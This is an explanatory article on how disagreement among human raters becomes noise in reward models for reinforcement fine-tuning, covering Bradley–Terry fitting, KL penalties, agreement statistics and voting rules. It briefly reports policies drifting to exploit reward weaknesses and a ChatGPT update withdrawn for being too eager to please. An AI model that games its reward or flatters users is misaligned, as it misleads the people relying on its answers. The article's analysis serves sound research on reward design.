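# How disagreement among human raters becomes noise in the reward, and how reinforcement fine-tuning amplifies it

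## What is reinforcement fine-tuning, and where do human judgments enter it?

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a grader gives each answer a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. By this stage, the model has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. It has usually also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Developers use reinforcement fine-tuning to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful, and to improve a model's work in fields such as mathematics, programming and medicine.

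The reward is a number. For some tasks, such as coding, a computer can calculate it by checking whether the program passes its tests. Most chatbot requests can't be checked this way, so the reward has to come, directly or indirectly, from someone's judgment of what makes a good answer.

### One step of training

A language model assigns some probability to every possible answer to a prompt and draws its reply from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Researchers call the distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. This is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to increase that reward.

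OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for outside developers, describes a cycle of sampling several answers to a prompt, grading them, and applying a "policy-gradient" update, which adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI is winding down the service that the guide covers, but its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes essentially the same cycle in the training of ChatGPT.

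Suppose the model writes four answers and they score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each score, here the average of 0.6, to get that answer's advantage. The best answer has an advantage of +0.3 and becomes more likely, the worst has −0.3 and becomes less likely, and the two in the middle have no effect on the update. If all four had scored 0.6, the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. This is why OpenAI tells developers that the method doesn't help on a task where the model always gets the minimum or always gets the maximum score. Because the model learns from differences in reward, a difference that exists only because of who did the grading affects it as much as a real difference of the same size.

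Repeated many thousands of times, these pushes can carry the model a long way from where it began. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, explain the danger: when the reward is an imperfect guide to quality, the policy may drift towards answers that exploit its weaknesses. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model, meaning the model as it stood before this stage. Training then looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

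$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward r over prompts x and the policy's answers y. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence.

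To see the effect of β, suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, and the answers score 1.0 and 0.8. Moving to a 90–10 split in favour of the better answer raises the average reward from 0.90 to 0.98, a gain of 0.08. The divergence for that move is about 0.37. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.37, which outweighs the gain, but at β = 0.1 it is under 0.04 and the move is worthwhile. A small β therefore means strong optimisation, because the policy will move far from the reference model for a slight gain in reward. Notation varies, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses β for the inverse of this coefficient, so in its formulas a large β means strong optimisation.

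### Where the reward comes from

The simplest source of reward is a verifier, an automatic check that marks each answer right or wrong, such as a set of unit tests for a program or an answer key for a mathematics problem. A good verifier adds little noise to the reward, but Liu and colleagues point out that correct answers may be so rare among the samples that the model seldom receives a positive signal. An answer key doesn't measure tone, safety or helpfulness, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even in mathematics and coding a developer must also decide whether to reward style, consistency or length.

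When there is no verifier, human judgment becomes reward in one of three ways: people compare answers, experts write standards in advance, or users react to the answers they get.

In the classic method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. Developers collect these choices because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, especially for qualities like politeness or tone that have no single correct form.

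Training needs scores for a great many answers that no rater has ever seen. Developers therefore build a reward model: they take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and fit it to the raters' choices. The link between choices and numbers is an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

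If answers A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will choose A 50% of the time. The prediction rises to 73% if A is one point ahead and 88% if it is two points ahead. Fitting the model means inferring the scores from raters' votes. If 75% of raters chose A, the best-fitting scores put A about 1.1 points above B. Only the gap affects the predictions, so adding ten points to both scores leaves them unchanged. In its standard form, the model also gives each answer a single score for all raters.

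Direct preference optimization (DPO), one variant, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model does much of the comparing using a list of written principles, so human judgment enters through the wording of that list. Human raters still take part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks that paid crowd workers do to help improve its models.

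Experts can also set the standard in advance by writing a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria), which an automatic grader applies to every answer the model produces. The grader is often an AI judge, a second language model with instructions for scoring. In an example from OpenAI, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Each answer has a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. An exact text match checks the label, an AI judge scores the explanation from 0 to 1 against a reference answer, and each counts for half of the total. A correct label with an explanation scored 0.75 gets a total of 0.875.

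The scoring instructions in that example include choices another careful person could make differently. They assign 0.5 to an explanation with speculative statements and 0 to one that invents details of the policy. One sample answer states that the company encrypts data in transit, which the policy does not mention. It receives 0.5, as an unconfirmed assumption. A stricter reader could call it an invention and score it 0, and the model would then train on a different reward.

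Rubrics break the judgment into separate criteria. In *RubricArmor* (2026), the reward is the share of criteria that an AI judge marks as passed, so an answer marked as passing seven of ten scores 0.7. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes developers using rubrics both alongside verifiers and where no verifier exists. The choice of judge also affects the result. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on science questions improved from a rubric score of 0.232 to 0.643 when one judge supplied the reward, and to 0.594 when another did.

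Users also supply judgments, without being hired to do so. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) turns "Love Reactions", a heart emoji that users can attach to an answer, into a reward signal. Most answers receive no heart, but a large service still collects many, and they correlate with users coming back. Other possible signals include thumbs up or down, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the conversation continues. OpenAI added thumbs data to the reward for a ChatGPT update in April 2025, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

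Such reactions are easy to collect but measure quality only loosely. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to improve chatbots already in public use, found that people often withhold a thumbs-up from a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. A model that predicts thumbs then favours long answers over useful questions. The project stopped optimising these predictions directly and used them only as an extra score when ranking sampled answers. Such reactions also usually can't show disagreement, because only one user reacts to a given answer.

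Large developers mix these sources. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules and whether users like the answer, and says their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. Choosing those weights is another human judgment, which raters never see.

### Measuring agreement

How much this matters depends on how often raters disagree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. Its weakness is that raters who guess will also agree some of the time.

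Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It divides the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart rate recordings as normal or abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%. Given how often each uses the two labels, they would be expected to agree on 52% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.69.

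Krippendorff's alpha uses a similar idea. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, for both categories and numerical scores, and when some ratings are missing. The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores and estimates the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or random error.

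All of these figures need context to interpret. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that kappa falls when one category is rare, even if raters seldom disagree, and that readers should not compare its values across studies except in broad terms. They add that alpha does not separate a rater's consistent bias from random error. This distinction matters in the obstetric example, where pairs of the five obstetricians agree on 73% of the recordings on average. Without the one who calls far more recordings abnormal than the others do, average agreement rises to 88%. Much of the disagreement came from one person with a different threshold, which need not reflect carelessness.

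Two raters who agree on 75% of choices between two answers may share a view on only half of them. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs of answers, both raters see the same clear winner on 50 and each tosses a coin on the other 50. They will agree on the 50 clear pairs and, by chance, on about 25 of the rest. Correcting for the 50% agreement expected from coin tosses alone gives (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. Agreement between two raters also differs from the size of a majority. If 75% of a large group prefers answer A, two members drawn at random will agree only 62.5% of the time.

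OpenAI advises its customers to choose tasks on which qualified experts, working independently, reach the same answer. A general chatbot cannot be limited to such tasks. It has to give advice, explain contested subjects and decide how blunt or cautious to be, yet the usual training method still reduces every answer to one number. According to Halpern and colleagues, this method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of a common truth. The optimiser then pushes the model towards whatever scored higher, whether because it was better, because of who happened to be rating that day, or because of a standard that a third of the raters would have rejected.

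## Why do careful people disagree about which answer is better?

In the projects that established RLHF, two raters typically picked the same answer about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that paid labellers choosing the better of two summaries of a Reddit post agreed with each other 72% of the time, and that the researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 73%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which about 40 contractors ranked answers to customers' prompts. They agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group whose rankings weren't used for training agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*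 (2022) reports lower agreement, about 63%, between the company's researchers and its crowd workers. Anthropic had largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

More time and expertise do not eliminate disagreement. In *GDPval* (2025), a test built from professional tasks, experts in the relevant occupation averaged over an hour per comparison and still agreed only 71% of the time. Near-perfect agreement requires a much narrower question. In *MKA* (2026), raters checked professional work against criteria such as a computed value or a required field, and pairs of raters agreed 99.8% of the time.

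An agreement rate of 73% can come from careless mistakes or from differing standards. If all raters hold the same view of every pair but click on the wrong answer 16% of the time, two of them will agree on 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²). Two raters drawn at random will also agree 73% of the time if nobody misclicks but 84% of the pool hold one standard and 16% hold the opposite one. A large enough majority vote recovers the shared view in the first pool, but in the second it recovers the larger group's view and the minority's disappears from the data. Asking everyone the same questions twice would tell the two pools apart, but few preference datasets include such repeats.

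Raters disagree for at least four reasons. They make slips, such as missing a factual error. The prompt may leave out something they need to know, so each fills the gap differently. They may have lasting differences of taste or principle. Sometimes they have no view until someone asks, so they make one up. Adding raters reliably reduces only the effect of slips, and only under certain conditions.

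### Slips and missing context

In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of that increase presumably came from one person pointing out what the other had missed, and some may have come from one person giving in to the other. Voting helped less. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

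Averaging the ratings of many people cancels out their mistakes only if they make those mistakes independently. Anthropic did not expect its crowd workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. If no rater tries the link, they all make the same mistake, and adding more raters does not correct it.

Other disagreements start with the prompt. InstructGPT's labellers had not written the prompts themselves, so they had to infer what each customer wanted. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) measured the effect of such missing information in a dataset for evaluating medical AI. The dataset has 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a written criterion, usually with two physicians to a case. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They said yes 77% of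 the time, and two people answering yes at random at that rate would split on only about 35% of cases, so agreement corrected for chance is a little under 0.4.

A separate group of physicians had tagged many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The odds that raters disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous as when there was no uncertainty. The odds were no higher when the only uncertainty was that medicine had no settled answer. Adding raters would measure disagreement of the first kind more precisely, but supplying the missing fact might remove it. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

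A vague question to the raters can cause disagreement, just as a vague prompt can. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed on 61.65% of comparisons when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69.00% of comparisons for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. The single question left each worker to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, a decision the developer has to make when the questions are separate.

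### Taste and principle

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, give the most detailed account of everyday disagreement. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose makers had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and marked one as slightly or significantly better, or the two as tied. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences by counting a one-point gap as slight and a gap of two or more as significant.

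"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" calls a pair of answers diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs on which every vote was a tie or a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between raters, measured by Cohen's kappa weighted to penalise large gaps more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

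The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself as a server and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
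| Length | Whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace, in 356 words or in 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two regional styles of hot pot, compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, with or without the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics | 10% | 10% |
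| Safety | Asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one answer rejects the idea and the other lists some | 16% | 0% |
| Capability | Given a garbled sum, one answer calls it impossible to evaluate and the other attempts a reading | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government: one answer refuses, the other welcomes the question | 5% | 4% |
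| Two ways of refusing | Two answers object differently to a question with a loaded premise about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | An answer recommends the wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Errors contribute to only 14% and 24% of the diverging pairs. More than three quarters involve things like length, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than mistakes. Reward models trained in the usual way still score many of these pairs as decisively as if the raters had agreed.

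The conclusion that most disagreement is not error looks sound, but the causes are less certain. The researchers inferred them by reading each pair of answers, and when three of them independently coded new examples, their kappa was only about 0.59. Even when two answers differ in length, that difference may not have decided anyone's vote. Because each person voted only once, we also can't tell whether someone who chose the 53-word answer would choose it again a few days later.

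A small study of psychiatrists offers stronger evidence of lasting differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models to invented mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and practising on examples. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

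The intraclass correlation for a single rater, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, was only 0.269 across all eight qualities. Researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. For individual qualities, it ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries", or how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI, to 0.295 for active listening. Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where individual scores differed from the average by about 0.6 points, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. But the psychiatrists disagreed just as much about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations as they did about those on suicide.

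In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different idea of a good answer. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and was satisfied with most answers that avoided it. Expert B worried about answers so cold or generic that the user would close the chat and never seek help. Expert C stressed cultural context, and gave a high mark for boundaries only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a 2 for boundaries. Expert A required only that an answer suggest professional help and not be presented as therapy. Of the 170 answers that A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave 163 a 2.

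Although people can invent reasons after the fact, C's stated rule fits the scores closely, and lapses of attention are unlikely to produce 332 identical marks. Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training would help, since experts who talked until they agreed might only be conforming to the group. The study had only three psychiatrists, all from US training programmes, so it can show that such a conflict exists but not how common it is. Each psychiatrist also scored every answer only once, so the study can't show how much of the remaining variation would recur if they scored the answers again.

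In the much larger HealthBench data, by contrast, the physician's identity explains only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points. Most physicians were about equally strict. But two equally strict physicians can still disagree about particular cases, and such disagreements fall into the 81.8% of variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explains, along with slips and changes of mind.

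The difference in tasks probably explains some of the contrast. HealthBench's physicians judged whether an answer met one written criterion, while the psychiatrists had to decide for themselves how explicit a good boundary should be. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, also found that agreement between two experts depended heavily on which quality they were judging. Their kappa was 0.80 for "soothe", 0.69 for "reframe" and 0.40 for "endorse", though the last figure is very uncertain.

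### Judgments made up on the spot

Political scientists have known since the 1960s that many people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and give an unrelated answer when asked again months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that something similar happens in RLHF. They use the survey researchers' term "non-attitude" for a response with no opinion behind it. A "constructed preference" has slightly more substance, because the person forms it when asked, from whatever consideration comes to mind.

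To look for both, they searched two datasets for cases in which the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice, and counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, 136 of 683 such pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. The PluriHarms result is hard to interpret because four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in how harmful they actually were. On the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

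The clearest cases are 44 in PRISM in which a rater gave clearly different scores to exactly the same answer from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these to non-attitudes, such as when one person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, and a reader could fairly see that reply as balanced or as evasive. In PluriHarms, one rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

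Adding more raters would average such responses away if they scattered evenly around a true value, but in PluriHarms they leaned in one direction. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this lean could be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The flipped verdicts also aren't necessarily more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

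Choices between two answers can be unstable too, even when people judge on their own behalf. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called their choice much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but participants didn't have to guess what another user wanted. If people repeat their own choice only about two times in three, 70% agreement between strangers is less surprising.

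Slight preferences may be unstable because the two answers often differ little in quality. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Anthropic's data in which a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One answer is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The dataset records a winner even though this is a near-tie, a pair whose answers are almost equally good or on which raters are almost evenly split.

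People can be only weakly committed to such choices, as an experiment on "choice blindness" shows. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer's link with the morning star comes from the planet Venus. When the rival answer, which called Lucifer a planet, was presented as their choice, they praised it as specific and accurate.

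The experiment provides better evidence about explanations than about choices. Participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, so they may have chosen for a sound reason and then forgotten which text they chose. Some of their explanations did draw on the answer they had originally picked. Even so, the experiment means that a rater's written justification is weak evidence of a settled view. AI judges don't easily solve this problem, since some of them also accept and defend a choice they never made.

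Made-up judgments average out only if nothing pushes them all the same way. Wording, page layout and working conditions could all do so. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful or distressing work may gradually change what raters reward. Suppose rested raters choose the warmer of two answers 50% of the time and worn-down raters choose it 60% of the time. If half of all labels come from worn-down raters, the data will show a 55% preference for warmth, however many people the developer hires. This hypothesis is still untested. The paper only proposes a way to check for the effect, and most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing chatbot answers.

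### What more raters can fix

The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of psychological testing, shows how quickly averaging removes independent errors. Let φ be the reliability of one rater, as given by the intraclass correlation: the share of the variation that comes from the answers. The remaining share, 1 − φ, comes from the raters. Averaging the scores of k independent raters leaves the first part as it was and divides the second by k, so the reliability of the average is

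$$\frac{\varphi}{\varphi+\frac{1-\varphi}{k}} \;=\; \frac{k\varphi}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

With φ = 0.2 and 16 raters, the formula gives a reliability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8, which researchers generally regard as good. With φ = 0.09, close to the psychiatrists' figure for boundaries, reaching 0.8 takes about 41 raters. When Jafari and colleagues averaged their three psychiatrists' ratings, reliability rose from 0.087 to about 0.22 for boundaries and from 0.269 to about 0.52 overall, as the formula predicts. The summarisation project usually collected one label per comparison, to cover more comparisons with the same labour.

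A reliability of 0.8 means that the averages from a second panel of the same size, drawn from the same pool, would correlate with the first panel's at about 0.8. An average can be repeatable without matching any rater's view. Suppose half of all psychiatrists share Expert A's standard for boundaries and give an answer a 4, while the other half share Expert C's and give it a 2. A panel of 41 will average close to 3, and a panel of a thousand closer still, though no member would give the answer a 3. If three quarters of the raters held C's standard, the average would be just as stable at 2.5. Hiring more raters measures the mix of standards in the pool more exactly, but someone still has to decide which standard the model should follow.

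Averaging can also remove one rater's influence entirely. If C gives every answer to a prompt a 2, that score contributes equally to every average and drops out when the algorithm subtracts the baseline. If A and C were the only raters, A's preferences would then decide the whole update. C's objection, that the answers don't remind the user they are talking to an AI, would have no effect until the model happened to write an answer that did. If only one of the two scored each answer instead, the reward would also reflect how lenient that rater is. On boundaries, A scored the same answers 1.7 points higher than C on average, so an answer scored by A would usually beat an equally good one scored by C.

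## What does a reward model learn from split judgments?

Each training example for a reward model consists of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer the rater preferred. It usually doesn't include the rater's reasons, how strongly they felt, or what they would say if asked again. A small gap between two fitted scores can therefore mean that raters agree but make mistakes, hold opposite views, or don't care, and training treats all three the same way.

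### Random mistakes shrink the gaps

Suppose a share p of raters would choose answer A over answer B if nobody made a slip, and that slips flip each label with probability ε. A label favours A if the rater preferred A and made no slip, or preferred B and did slip. The share of labels favouring A is therefore

$$p_{\text{obs}} \;=\; (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) \;=\; \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

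With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this comes to 0.74. In the Bradley–Terry model the score gap is the log-odds of the preference, so it falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. A still scores higher. Random flips multiply every preference's distance from 50% by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 here. The order reverses only if more than half of the labels are wrong.

Random mistakes shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. At the same flip rate, a 60% preference loses about 40% of its gap, which falls from 0.41 to 0.24, while a 99% preference loses about 70%, falling from 4.60 to 1.35. A unanimous preference shows up as an 80-20 split, a gap of 1.39. Serious faults therefore look more like minor ones. For a close pair, random mistakes also mean that it takes about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²) to be equally sure which answer raters prefer.

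In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the recorded winner gets the higher score, fell fairly little until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Keeping 79% can leave a model close to chance, since guessing gets half of the pairs right. For example, a model whose best accuracy was 70% would drop to about 55%.

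Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between the two responses' scores. A reward model that gives the winner a 55% chance has the same accuracy as one that gives it 90%. When Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities clustered closer to 50%, even where accuracy barely changed. The smaller gaps matter in the next stage of training, which maximises reward minus a KL penalty weighted by β, so halving every gap has the same effect as doubling β.

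Lower confidence can also improve a reward model's calibration. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the predictions come true. On UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model, flipping 30% of the labels cut this error from 0.183 to 0.086, so the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

### Two camps can look like one mild preference

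The formula assumes that all the labels come from one underlying preference. Now suppose that 55% of raters belong to a camp that picks A with probability 0.95, and the other 45% belong to a camp that picks B with probability 0.95. The share of labels favouring A is

$$0.55 \times 0.95 + 0.45 \times 0.05 = 0.545$$

A population in which every rater chooses A 54.5% of the time produces the same overall share for A as the divided population. The reward model learns a gap of 0.18 in both cases, although nobody in the divided population has that mild preference. One camp's own gap is +2.94 and the other's is −2.94.

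A third population also fits. If 91% of raters have no preference and pick at random because the form demands a choice, while 9% always pick A, the share is again 54.5%. The three populations differ only on questions that most preference datasets never ask:

| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Raters who would tick "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
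| Everyone leans slightly towards A | 49.6% | 49.6% | 0% |
| Two opposed camps | 49.6% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Mostly indifferent | 49.6% | 45.5% | 91% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot separate such populations, no matter how many a developer collects. Any test for telling two of them apart will be wrong at least half the time on one of the two. Asking the same rater twice reveals lasting disagreement. If A is scored +1 and B is scored −1, this disagreement can be measured as the variance of raters' average choices, which is exactly twice the difference between the first two columns of the table. A "no preference" option reveals indifference, and a developer who wants to measure both needs to make both changes to the form.

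The three populations call for different responses. If raters share a mild preference, more labels would help to establish it. If they form two camps, someone has to choose a standard or serve the camps separately. If most are indifferent, either answer will do, or the question needs rewriting. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule that used only ordinary labels, with 512 per question, was little better than guessing when it chose whether to average, personalise or ask for more information. Adding repeated questions and an option to abstain made the choices reliable, which is expected because the data were generated to match the theory.

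Their proof assumes that the rater judges afresh the second time. If a rater remembers the first choice and repeats it to seem consistent, an opinion made up on the spot will look like a lasting one. Repeat judgments therefore need some delay, and even then they measure how stable an opinion is, not whether the rater has good reasons for it.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without knowing which rater gave each label, no method that minimises an average loss over the data can reliably recover how much score gaps vary from one rater to another, even with unlimited data. Ordinary reward-model training is one of these methods.

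Counting one vote per person also leaves out how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose 60% of raters value A two points above B, and 40% value B four points above A. On average, B is worth 0.4 points more. But under the logistic model, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second picks B 98% of the time, so A gets about 54% of the votes and the reward model scores it higher. The logistic curve flattens at the top, so doubling the strength of a preference from two points to four raises the chance of a vote for the preferred answer by only 10 percentage points.

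Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how to recover the average value users place on each chatbot from their comparisons. Repeating the same comparison with the same user works, and the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between any two chatbots. Existing data contain far fewer repeats than needed. A January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

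The method infers how strong a preference is from how consistent it is. This is a Bradley–Terry assumption, and it is easy to doubt because someone may choose bullet points over paragraphs every time and hardly care. Halpern and colleagues describe other ways to learn more from each rater, including asking for the best of three answers and recording how long a choice takes, but each needs its own assumptions.

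### Training applies a voting rule

Developers who collect several votes on a pair often keep only the majority's choice. This works well against careless mistakes. If 74% of labels favour A, the majority of three random raters will favour A 83% of the time. With the two camps above, 54.5% of labels favour A, and taking the majority of three raises this only to 56.7%. In both cases the dataset records only which response won, so a 2–1 vote looks the same as a 3–0 vote.

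Taking a majority vote before training can also change which answer scores highest. Halpern and colleagues explain that, when data is unlimited and each answer's score can be set independently, Bradley–Terry training on individual votes ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a random rater prefers the answer to a random alternative from the comparison pool. Training on majority labels instead gives the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

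Suppose 51% of raters put answer A first, the other 49% put it last, and 90% prefer B to C. Majority labels rank A first because it beats both B and C, even though almost half of the raters like it least. Individual votes rank B first because it wins 69.5% of its comparisons on average (49% against A and 90% against C), while A wins 51%. Individual votes thus favour the answer that most people find acceptable, which critics of the Borda rule consider a bias towards blandness.

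Sometimes no ranking matches every majority preference. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the classic example of three voters who rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A score that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so it cannot match all three majorities. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, leaving exact ties aside, a single score can match every majority preference if and only if the preferences contain no such cycle.

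The scores a reward model learns from a cycle depend on which comparisons the developer collected. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives the answers equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair. If raters compared only A with B and B with C, the fit scores A 0.69 points above B, and B the same amount above C. It then predicts that 80% of raters would prefer A to C, when only 33% do. Developers build reward models mainly to predict comparisons that nobody made, so this kind of error is hard to rule out.

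Duplicates can also break the tie. Suppose the pool contains two paraphrases of C. B then wins 5/9 of its comparisons on average, each version of C wins half, and A wins 4/9, so B ranks first although no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates are common in this setting because a language model tends to produce many versions of the same answer.

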